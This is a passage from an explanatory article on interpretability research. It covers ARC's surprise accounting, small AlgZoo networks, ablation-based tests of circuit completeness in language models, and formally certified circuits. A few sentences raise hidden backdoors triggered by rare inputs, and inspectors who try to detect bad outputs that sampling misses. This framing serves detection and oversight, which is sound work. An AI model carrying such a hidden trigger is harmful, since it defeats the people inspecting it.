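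We first notice that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so noticing this adds 1 bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of inputs, so each output now contributes only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, and the total drops by more than half.

The next part of the explanation is the pattern of NOTs. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. On the eight pairs of wires that carry the inputs, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT. On the other seven pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Each of these 15 facts could have been otherwise, so together they add 15 bits to the explanation. As a result of this pattern, every input enters the two halves with opposite values. Each layer of gates halves this opposition on average, because an AND paired with an OR preserves it and two gates of the same kind destroy it. After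 three layers, the correlation between the two halves is −0.125. The chance that both are FALSE is therefore 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), or about 21.9%, so the final OR outputs TRUE about 78.1% of the time.

The last step is to notice that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits of surprise, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, the rules for negating ANDs and ORs, the bottom half is the negation of the top half. One of the two halves must therefore be true, so the output is always TRUE and has no remaining surprise.

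Finding the pattern of NOTs lowered the total only from 107.25 to 107.17 bits, because describing the pattern took 15 bits and reduced the remaining surprise by slightly more than 15. Someone who had found it could easily have concluded that it was irrelevant, even though an explanation at 23 bits was one step away. Plateaus like this one could be an obstacle for ARC, which hopes to find explanations of neural networks by gradient descent, a method that makes many small changes that each lower the total.

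### When to stop looking

Surprise accounting is a candidate for a completeness guarantee because it has a stopping rule. Hilton proposes comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization used to produce the behavior. A process that selects for a property found in only one in 2^k random circuits has applied k bits of optimization. When the total surprise matches the bits of optimization, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. An explanation with a much higher total has probably missed something, even if nobody can identify what.

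Hilton knew how much optimization went into the example circuit because he had built it. He chose the top half at random, copied and negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. A random circuit would fit this pattern with probability 2^−23, so the optimization is 23 bits, the same as the total surprise of the last explanation. Hilton concludes that there is no more structure to exploit, unless his construction was accidentally redundant or a pattern arose by chance.

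The construction was redundant, and a shorter explanation exists. De Morgan's laws let anyone push all the NOTs back to the inputs without changing what the circuit computes. This works for every circuit, so it adds no bits. After that, the output is always TRUE if the final gate is an OR, each input enters the two halves with opposite values, and no two matching gates are both ANDs. Two matching ORs are also fine, because changing an AND to an OR can only turn a FALSE into a TRUE. The final OR takes 1 bit and the opposite inputs take 8. A random pair of gates has a 3/4 chance of not being two ANDs, so the seven pairs take 7 × log₂(4/3), or about 2.9 bits. The total is about 12 bits with no surprise left over, compared with the 23 bits of optimization Hilton used.

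So a match between surprise and optimization is good evidence that an explanation can't be improved much further, but it doesn't rule out a shorter one. The 12-bit explanation also fully explains the behavior while omitting a striking fact about the circuit, that the two halves are exact negations of each other, much as a proof based on C₁ alone can omit C₂. Satisfying the stopping rule for a stated behavior therefore doesn't establish circuit completeness.

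### Where the numbers come from

Nobody knows how many bits of optimization went into a trained network, because it wasn't built by hand. ARC offers the number of bits needed to store the weights as an upper limit. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, that is 16 billion bits. An explanation whose total surprise exceeds this limit cannot be the best one. A total below the limit shows little about whether the explanation is the best, because the true number of bits of optimization could be far lower.

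ARC's longer-term answer is to build the explanation while the network trains, so that it can account for all the optimization, including any that goes into a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a status report by one of ARC's researchers, still describes watching the training process as part of the plan. An inspector who receives only the finished network could not use this approach.

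The bit counts are also open to dispute. Counting the final OR as 1 bit assumes that the gate was equally likely to be an AND. Hilton bases his counts on a reference class, an imagined population of circuits in which one coin flip decides each gate and another decides whether each wire has a NOT. If each gate were equally likely to be any of the 16 functions of two inputs, noticing the same OR would add 4 bits. Hilton acknowledges that his choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to a formal theory. He would like to allow explanations that use other reference classes, or several at once, but much of the accounting remains informal.

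Measuring the surprise of an explanation is even harder for neural networks. One could count the length of its description, the information it gives about the activations, or the computation needed to use it. These measures may disagree, and ARC has not settled on one.

The score resembles minimum description length, which selects the model that minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data when encoded using that model. Hilton replies that the two have different purposes. Given 256 inputs all labeled TRUE, minimum description length would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting takes the original, complicated circuit as given and evaluates explanations of why it always outputs TRUE.

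In the example, the behavior to be explained was known because someone had already tried all 256 inputs. With a large network, an inspector is still trying to find out whether a bad output ever occurs. Hilton suggests starting from what sampling can establish, such as that the bad output occurs less than once in a million runs. The inspector would look for the explanation of this fact with the lowest total surprise, then work out how likely the bad output is according to that explanation. Hilton thinks the 23-bit explanation would probably still have the lowest total surprise if one knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time, and that explanation implies that the circuit always outputs TRUE.

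This is an attractive way to draw a much stronger conclusion from a limited sample, but it requires enough evidence. With 53 or fewer observed outputs, the explanation that mentions only the final OR has a lower total than the 23-bit one. The 40-bit trigger described earlier is a harder case, because the lowest-total explanation of a million clean runs could leave it out.

### Explaining a network with ten weights

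ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), also by Hilton, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC uses it to try surprise accounting on real networks. ARC now defines an explanation of such a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning an estimate deduced from the weights rather than from sampled runs. A network is fully understood when the estimate's total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

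ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no formal definition but illustrates the idea with an example. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0, and a hundred test inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n, because without a structural reason the hundred results reveal nothing about the other inputs. The same work says that explanations may be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. ARC wants an algorithm to use them, so even a complete explanation might not help a human inspector understand the network.

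The networks that ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers, one at a time, and output the position of the second-largest. Each has a set of hidden neurons, whose values h it updates with every new number x:

h(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh · h(t) + W_hi · x(t))

After the last number, a third set of weights converts h into one logit for each position. The inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

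The smallest network that ARC analyzes in detail has two hidden neurons, reads two numbers and has ten weights. The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller one, and the network gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Let Δ be the second position's logit minus the first's. The network is right when Δ has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. Because ReLU only switches between zero and a straight line, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and within each wedge

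Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where both coefficients are positive. In four of the wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. The answer has to flip from one position to the other in the remaining two, so there the coefficients must be almost equal. ARC itemizes the surprise as follows.

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the hidden neurons so that both input weights are +1 or −1 | 0 |
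| Check the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the form of Δ | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to about one part in 2^11 in each of two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Rescaling adds no surprise because it produces an equivalent network whatever the weights are, and the deduction adds none for the same reason. The resulting estimate of the error rate is one in 2π × 2^11, or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Almost no surprise is left, so the total is about 40 bits.

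ARC considers this a full understanding because 40 bits "plausibly" matches the optimization that training applied. Training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal in those two wedges, which accounts for 22 of the bits. ARC's judgment is reasonable, but nobody measured the optimization. If the weights are stored at 32 bits each, the upper limit on it is 320 bits, which is too high to confirm the match. The analysis does pass a practical test, since ARC used it to write a network by hand, with every weight +1 or −1, that gets every answer right.

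Checking wedges one by one would not work for a deeper network. The number of wedges grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. By ARC's standard, a list of wedges would then no longer count as a full understanding, even if every entry were correct.

### From 32 weights to 432

The next network reads three numbers, has four hidden neurons and 32 weights, and is 98.5% accurate. ARC shortened the analysis by finding approximate symmetries, which let it treat several cases as one. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the first, and it has not made that claim about any larger network. The analysis again led to a better network built by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

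The next network has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, reads ten numbers, and is 95.3% accurate. ARC put substantial effort into explaining it and partly succeeded. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate circuit. Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. Three more neurons build on this pair. Two of them, neurons 1 and 6, compute the maximum with one recent number left out, minus the latest number. These values help with the task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

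ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network with 22 hidden neurons that reaches 99% accuracy. But it gives three reasons why its explanation of the trained network is incomplete. First, the five neurons ARC understands have few strong connections, while most of the other 11 are densely connected. Second, most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the hand-built network, so the hand-built network doesn't show how the trained one does the task. Third, every description of a neuron is approximate, and ARC has not accounted for the errors, which matter more as the neurons get more complicated.

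ARC calls the explanation of the five neurons incomplete because it doesn't lead to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, though an ordinary interpretability paper might present it as a success. This is an advantage of ARC's approach, since it exposes the gap without anyone having to know what the other neurons do. ARC has issued a public challenge to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It would consider success a major breakthrough, and it considers a full understanding of the network even harder to achieve.

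At least two people have since taken up the problem. One found a simple formula that reproduces the activity of four neurons almost perfectly from the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. This left most of the other neurons unexamined and did not explain how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

Martin Keane studied the whole network and found that its accuracy rises to 100% when all the inputs except the two largest are set to zero. Removing almost any neuron does serious damage, so few are irrelevant. In Keane's description, the hidden values follow a spiral over time, the output weights convert the angle into a position, and a smaller correction separates the second-largest number from the largest. Hilton asked whether this description could become an estimate of accuracy, by deducing the correlations from the weights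 instead of just observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once that pattern is known, each step is linear, and the steps combine into a single matrix that can be analyzed with ordinary algebra. Each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy needs its own matrix. Keane was unsure whether this was what Hilton had asked for. Neither attempt is a full explanation in ARC's sense.

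ARC has shifted towards trying to match the accuracy of sampling, including on wide networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). These networks have no learned structure to explain. For trained networks, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC has no complete account of how to describe structure or what to do once someone has pointed it out. It also says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

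ARC's best guess in the status report is that the answer lies in a branch of computer science that measures an object by the programs that could produce it. One such measure, sophistication, is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the object looks like a random member. For a network, that set would act as a reference class derived from the network's own structure, so the class might not have to be chosen arbitrarily. However, sophistication is impossible to compute without a time limit on the programs, and ARC has not yet worked out a version for trained networks.

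## The case for showing by experiment that a circuit is complete

By ARC's standard, nobody fully understands a trained network of 432 weights. Circuit researchers can study language models with millions or billions of weights because they rely on experiments instead of deductions from the weights. They list the parts that they believe produce one behavior, ablate parts of the network in various combinations, and check whether the results agree with the list. They hope to support a claim of circuit completeness, which means that the list includes every part the network uses for the behavior.

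### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues set the precedent in 2022 with a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that picks the right name to finish a sentence. They judged the circuit by three criteria, all based on F, the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names.

Faithfulness compares the circuit's score, 3.10, with the network's, 3.56. Completeness requires the circuit's and network's scores to stay close whichever subset K of the circuit C is removed from both. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the scores after the removal the incompleteness score.

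Minimality keeps the list from containing parts that do nothing. Without it, a "circuit" consisting of the whole network would pass the other two tests perfectly. For every part v in the circuit, there must be some set K for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. K is there because a part with a spare looks useless until someone removes the spare. Every head in the circuit passed, though two of them changed the score by only about 1% of the network's total.

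The circuit has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues used three methods to look for ones that would reveal incompleteness. They drew ten subsets at random. They removed whole functional groups, such as all the heads that copy the name. They also ran a greedy search, which built a subset K one head at a time to make the incompleteness score as large as possible.

The random subsets and the functional groups all gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores as high as 3.09, almost as large as the entire network's score of 3.56. The listed subsets contain only four to seven heads each, but these heads come from several functional groups, so the researchers could not tell what the circuit was missing. They acknowledge that the circuit fails the hardest tests.

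The ten random subsets were not strong evidence. Testing random subsets is a form of sampling, so the arithmetic for clean test runs applies here too. If a quarter of all subsets, about 17 million, had high incompleteness scores, ten random draws would still miss all of them more than 5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the spare heads and those that push against the right answer. It came within 0.1 of the network's score, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. Tests with random subsets and functional groups of heads showed that it was incomplete. The full circuit, with 13 more heads, did better on these easier tests, but the greedy search, the hardest test, found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

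### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found some of those 13 heads unexpectedly, when they ablated the three main name-copying heads and backup heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, using an effect-size cutoff that they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like the original heads. After the ablation, one head that normally pushes against the right name began to push for it.

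They suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to cope without them, but they did not establish the cause. The backups make it harder to define a complete list of parts, because a head that is idle in the intact network can be essential in a damaged one. Other heads may become active only when the backups are also removed, so a researcher who keeps adding such heads to the list has no clear point at which to stop.

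The simplest case of the problem is an OR gate with two inputs. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built one from a tiny transformer, along with an AND gate and an "ADDER", which sums its inputs. In each, two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, output fixed numbers, and a final step turns their sum x into the gate's output. Both heads output 1, except in the ADDER, where A₂ outputs 1.5.

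| Gate | Final step | Both heads | A₁ removed | A₂ removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Removing either head alone from the OR gate doesn't change the output, so a search that tests each part with everything else in place misses both. A search that makes each harmless removal permanent does slightly better, because it keeps one of them. If A₁ is tested first, it is removed, and A₂ stays in the circuit because removing it would now change the output. Testing A₂ first would leave only A₁.

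This flaw affects most of the automated methods that followed the 2022 study. Many of them search for edges, the connections that carry one part's output to another. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and ablating them one by one is slow. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) improved a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges from a few runs. The improved method often found more faithful circuits than the earlier version, even where both versions' circuits overlapped heavily with those researchers had found by ablation. But it still scores each edge separately, so it cannot reliably detect two edges that can replace each other.

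### Searching from both directions

To fix this, Chen and colleagues run the search in both directions. The usual direction, which they call noising, starts with the network running on a normal input and replaces activations with ones from a corrupted input, such as a sentence with a different name. Denoising starts with the corrupted run and restores normal activations one at a time. In the OR gate, restoring either head changes the output from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both. But it has trouble with AND gates, because restoring one head isn't enough to change the output. ADDER gates show up in both directions.

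The combined method adds the two effects and keeps the edges with the largest totals. Comparing the two searches also sorts the edges by type. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, an edge that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and an edge that both find belongs to an ADDER.

Chen and colleagues added denoising to three existing search methods and tested the modified methods on GPT-2 small. The three tasks were the name task, completing a year so that a war ended after it began, and choosing a pronoun that agreed with its subject. The researchers compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges.

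They measured completeness by removing the whole circuit from the network and checking that the behavior was lost. They used this common substitute for trying many subsets K because testing too few subsets can mislead. By this measure, the combined circuits were noticeably more complete than the ordinary ones. The improvement was largest for the gradient method, which on its own misses OR gates entirely.

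They also repeated each search 30 times with different random seeds. If a method picks one of two interchangeable edges by chance, its circuits should vary from run to run. Adding denoising reduced this variation. For 5,000-edge circuits on the name task, the average number of edges on which two runs disagreed fell by about 510 for a method that learns which edges to keep, by 127 for one that removes edges in sequence, and by 15 for the gradient method. Agreement between runs is only indirect evidence of completeness, since the gradient method was already the most consistent of the three partly because it missed every OR gate.

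Faithfulness hardly changed for two of the three methods, and Chen and colleagues say their contribution is mainly theoretical. Still, they explain clearly why a faithful circuit can be incomplete, and their remedy takes little extra work.

### Removing the circuit

The substitute test is weaker than the subset test it replaces because it covers only the case where K, in the completeness formula, is the whole circuit. Removing K then leaves an empty circuit, which scores zero, so the incompleteness score is small only if the network without the circuit also scores close to zero. The faithfulness test covers the case where K is the empty set. A circuit of 26 heads that passes both tests has therefore passed on only two of its 67 million subsets.

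Chen and colleagues' own analysis shows that a circuit can pass the removal test while listing only one input from each AND gate, because removing one input is enough to disable the gate. A faithfulness test would expose the omission, because the circuit would fail when run alone. The two tests therefore complement each other on AND and OR gates.

They can still miss parts when a unit works in another way. Suppose three heads each output 1, and a unit computes

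ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2)

from their sum x. The result is 1 if at least two heads are present and 0 otherwise. Consider a circuit that lists only A₁ and A₂. Run alone, it gives the right output. Removing it leaves only A₃, and the output drops to 0. The circuit passes both tests although a third of the parts are missing from it. The subset test exposes the omission when K is A₁, because the circuit then has one head left and fails, while the network has two and succeeds.

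Searching in both directions also fails here if the search tests each head separately. Removing one head from the intact unit leaves two, and restoring one head to an empty unit gives only one, so neither changes the output. Chen and colleagues' proofs concern single AND, OR and ADDER gates connected directly to the output. How often trained networks contain units that behave like this one is an empirical question.

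The removal test does guard against a different mistake, which is finding a subnetwork that can produce a behavior but the network doesn't rely on. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, distinguish a sufficient circuit, which produces the behavior alone, from a necessary one, which the network needs for the behavior. They looked for the weights that let a language model predict the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, which has about a billion weights, they kept 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings (which convert tokens to and from lists of numbers) and set the rest of those weights to zero. The resulting predictions closely followed the statistics of token pairs.

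Their search also found such subnetworks in models with random weights, although the match was worse. A flexible enough search can apparently build a behavior from parts that training never arranged for it. Chang and Bergen therefore also removed their subnetworks from the trained models. This severely damaged the models' predictions, which is good evidence that the models depend on those weights but doesn't show that the list of weights is complete.

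### Sixty-seven heads for learning from examples

A more recent circuit shows how much the result can depend on the ablation. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models learn a labeling rule from examples in the prompt. The prompt might label sentences about bad meals "bar" and sentences about pleasant evenings "foo", then give a new sentence for the model to label. They worked mainly on Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion weights and 1,152 attention heads.

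According to their account, heads in the middle layers record at each label what kind of sentence came before it. At the new sentence, heads in the upper layers find labels that followed the same kind of sentence and copy them to the output. Other heads, which they call brakes, suppress the most recent label, which the model would otherwise be biased towards.

Gao and Gao named 67 heads and tested whether these were enough. They kept those heads and the late feed-forward blocks, and replaced the output of every other head with a reference value, but only at the last position in the prompt, where the model gives its answer. The test therefore covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

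The table gives the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 1 means the model assigns the right label about 2.7 times the probability of the wrong one. Some prompts used rare invented words as labels, and others used short symbols such as "foo".

| Heads kept | Reference value | Margin, rare words | Margin, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1.14 | 0.55 |
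| 67 named heads | Average over ordinary text | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| Random set of the same size | Average over ordinary text | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| No heads | Average over ordinary text | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| 79 heads | Another prompt with the same labels | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of about the same size | Another prompt with the same labels | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| No heads | Another prompt with the same labels | 0.19 | −0.14 |

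When the reference is averages over ordinary text, the 67 heads do no better than random ones, so someone who had run only this version of the test would have rejected the circuit. Gao and Gao argue that the reference is at fault. These averages are much further from the heads' usual outputs than averages over similar prompts are, and replacing a thousand heads with them gives the later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. Their argument is convincing, because a test that every set of heads fails equally can't be used to distinguish good circuits from bad ones.

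Gao and Gao searched for missing heads and added twelve, bringing the circuit to 79. With a closely matched reference, the enlarged circuit clearly beats random heads and keeps 59% of the margin on rare words and 49% on symbols. If the reference is an average over prompts with the same labels, the circuit keeps 77% on rare words and 60% on symbols.

Even a reference that looks well matched can mislead. In an early version of the test, Gao and Gao took the replacement values from the next prompt in the dataset, which happened to contain the same sentences with a different pair of labels. This accidentally gave the circuit helpful information through the parts they meant to switch off. On symbol labels, the 79-head circuit scored 0.49 above the intact network, but 0.28 below it after they corrected the mistake.

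### When the circuit outperforms the network

When Gao and Gao then tried meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", the original circuit kept only about a quarter of the example-dependent part of the margin. They tested heads individually on the new prompts and added 110, which brought the circuit to 189 heads, about a sixth of the total. On this basis they call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

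The final circuit has a larger margin than the whole network. On the original prompts, when the reference is another prompt with the same labels, the circuit's margin is 2.40 on rare words and 1.44 on symbols, compared with 1.14 and 0.55 for the whole network. Gao and Gao explain that many of the heads left out are also brakes, so removing them raises the margin. This supports the claim that the circuit contains enough to produce the right answer. But faithfulness, as Wang and colleagues defined it, requires the circuit's score to be close to the whole network's. A circuit that more than doubles the margin is missing parts that affect the behavior, even if those parts only make the right answer less likely.

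The search for missing heads was also vulnerable to the OR-gate problem because it ablated one head at a time. In two neighboring layers, removing the unnamed heads individually produced losses on rare words that added up to only 0.01, but removing them all together produced a loss of 0.36. Gao and Gao noticed this because they also removed entire groups of layers from the remainder. They did not base their claim of completeness on removing subsets of the circuit from both the circuit and the network.

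Their results also complicate minimality. No head they measured directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. Removing any single head in the upper layers lowers the margin by at most 0.14, while removing 20 of the label-reading heads together lowers it by 0.74. When a network spreads a task over so many heads, any cutoff for including a head in the circuit is partly a matter of choice.

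### What a passed test would establish

Even if someone tested every subset of a circuit and found no large gap, the result would apply only to one behavior, measured by one score, F, on one input distribution. Because F is an average, the circuit could still be too confident on some prompts and not confident enough on others.

The choice of prompts can hide behavior that an analysis has missed. GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in only 0.7% of Wang and colleagues' usual sentences. They used their knowledge of the circuit to write harder ones, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle so that both names appear twice. The network then favored the wrong name 23% of the time. This is a success for their explanation, though they concede that someone could have found such sentences without it. They also found heads behaving in ways that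 their analysis had not covered, because no sentence in the original set repeated both names.

The result would also depend on the unit of analysis. Wang and colleagues listed only attention heads and left every feed-forward block running. When they ablated all the feed-forward blocks after the first, the score fell from 3.56 to −1.1, so the network now favored the wrong name. Even a complete list of heads would therefore leave out components that the task requires.

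Finally, the guarantee would depend on the ablation. Unlike the pessimal ablation in a compact proof, ablation with a single reference value does not bound what the rest of the network does when its activations take other values, as they may on unfamiliar inputs.

### From 26 heads to thousands of features

Smaller units can make an explanation more precise, but they also make circuits much larger. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features. They studied sentences that a reader may at first misread. For example, "The guitarist knew the song" might end there or continue with "was too long".

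In Pythia-70m, which has 70 million weights, researchers found circuits of 155 and 65 features for two types of sentence and interpreted every feature by hand. They measured faithfulness as the fraction of the network's preference that the circuit reproduced, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores were 0.20 and 3.48. A score far above 1 probably means the circuit lacks many of the features that weaken that preference. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, the scores were only 0.07 and 0.23.

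Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. That is too many to interpret by hand, and automatic labeling tended to overlook grammatical roles. Hanna and Mueller do not claim to have explained the full mechanism. They reasonably argue that the most influential features are enough to answer their questions about grammar, but a completeness guarantee would also have to cover the features they left out.

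Larger networks also have more edges. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) count 386,713 in Llama 3.2 1B, about twelve times as many as in GPT-2 small. They looked for circuits that explain the model's answer to a single question from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. With a standard gradient method, they needed about 200,000 edges, more than half of the total, to recover roughly 60% of the model's performance on a question.

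They then reworded each question nine times, derived a circuit from every version, and kept the one that best reproduced the model's behavior on the original question. This method reached the same 60% with only 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total. So the size of a published circuit can depend as much on the search as on the network. Choosing the best of ten circuits by the same score used to report the result also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. When Wu and Barez compared circuits of 500 edges for the name task, derived from different sentences and from the task as a whole, only 66 edges appeared in all of them. They take the shared edges as preliminary evidence of a common mechanism, but the remaining edges are hard to reconcile with each search having found the one complete circuit.

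The number of subsets doubles with every part added to a circuit.

| Behavior | Network | Size of circuit | Subsets to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right name | GPT-2 small | 26 heads | 67 million |
| Learning labels from examples | Qwen3-4B | 189 heads | About 10^57 |
| Answering one exam question | Llama 3.2 1B | 5,000 edges | About 10^1505 |

One way to reduce the work is to test only small subsets, such as the roughly 12.5 million pairs of edges in a 5,000-edge circuit. Testing every pair would find all cases in which two edges can replace each other, but it could miss a function with three or more backups. GPT-2 small has three main heads for copying the name and at least eight backups. Researchers can also search for the worst subsets, as Wang and colleagues did. Finding one large gap proves that a circuit is incomplete, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that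 the circuit is complete, which is one reason some researchers have turned to formal certificates.

A circuit can stay about the same size as the network grows. Chang and Bergen needed roughly 10 million weights to reproduce predictions based on the current token alone, whether the model had 70 million weights or a billion. But this is about the simplest behavior a language model has, and 10 million weights are far too many to test in every combination.

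## Certified circuits and decompositions that account for the whole network

An experiment on a circuit covers only the inputs and reference values that somebody tried. Some researchers therefore try to prove that a circuit matches the network under every change of a stated kind. Others split the whole network into parts that add up to it exactly, so they don't have to choose which parts to keep.

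### Agreement across a region of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify circuits in small image-recognition networks. They take a few reference images and let every pixel vary by up to ε, so that each image becomes the center of a region containing infinitely many others. Let G be the logit that the whole network gives to the correct class and C the logit that the circuit gives it, with values r in place of the remainder's activations. The circuit is input-robust if

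|C(z, r) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every image z in the regions

with r fixed, at zero in their experiments. It is patching-robust (patching is another word for ablation) if, for each reference image x,

|C(x, r(z)) − G(x)| ≤ δ for every image z in the regions

where r(z) stands for the remainder's activations when the whole network processes z. A patching-robust circuit passes not just with one reference value but with every value that the remainder takes anywhere in the regions.

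To check these properties, Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a region leads to an unwanted output. It calculates limits on the network's output across the region, and divides the problem into smaller cases when the limits are too loose. A verifier works on a single network, so they join the whole network and a copy of the circuit into one. For input robustness, both receive the same image, and the unwanted output is a difference of more than δ between their logits. For patching robustness, they receive different images, and the copy takes the remainder's activations from the whole network.

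The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network. The ordinary search in the table works the same way but checks agreement only on the reference images. A filter is a small pattern detector that a network slides across an image.

| Task | Parts | Average size, ordinary circuit | Average size, certified circuit | Ordinary circuits that are input-robust | Time per certified circuit |
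|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The ordinary search takes less than half a second and produces circuits of similar size, but most stop matching the network somewhere in the region. Circuits found with a single reference value, whether zeros or averages, do little better on patching robustness, where 33% to 63% pass. This is good evidence that agreement on a handful of inputs is fragile.

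However, the certificates cover very little. Each circuit is certified for only three images and small variations of them, and the digit network has only about 10,500 weights. Allowing larger variations also makes the circuits less useful as explanations, because they include nearly the whole network. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel in the digit images vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average certified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons.

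A certified circuit for the digit network might also still choose a different digit, because the tolerance allows the correct class's logit to differ by up to 2 and the other logits to differ by any amount. Under an alternative test, which required the correct digit to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary circuits passed.

### Minimal circuits leave out spares

Hadad and colleagues also prove statements about how small a circuit is. They illustrate four kinds of minimality with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. The network combines the parts' outputs with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Part v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ both output x₁, v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ always outputs 0. The two identical pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

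| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit exists | v₁ |

A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck at the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃, because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other and can only be removed together. The search is guaranteed to reach a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that circuits certified under both definitions have this property if the ablation values come from a region at least as large as the input region, and any mixture of activations from different images could also come from a single image. The second requirement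 is demanding because a network's parts seldom vary independently.

The example also shows why even the strongest minimality guarantee doesn't establish circuit completeness. The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} have no parts in common, yet each computes the network's output. In the earlier network with two identical circuits, C₁ alone would pass both robustness tests, because nothing C₂ does can make the output wrong. A minimal circuit that contains C₁ would therefore have to leave C₂ out.

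The same work comes closer to completeness with blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal breaks every circuit. C₁ alone is not a blocking set because C₂ takes over, but C₁ and C₂ together are one, so a list of blocking sets would reveal C₂. Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to calculate how small a circuit can be, and in the digit network they list only sets of up to three neurons. A function with three main heads and eight backups, like name-copying in GPT-2 small, could require sets of 11, and there are about 10^16 ways to choose 11 of that model's 144 heads.

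### Certifying the choice of examples

A circuit also depends on the examples that researchers use to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove that small changes to this set of examples would leave the circuit as it is. They delete each example with probability p, run an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A part is "certified in" if the search almost always selects it, which means in more than a fraction τ of runs. It is "certified out" if the search almost always omits it. The method abstains on all other parts and leaves them out of the circuit. The certified decisions then hold for any set of examples within r edits of the original, where

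r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down

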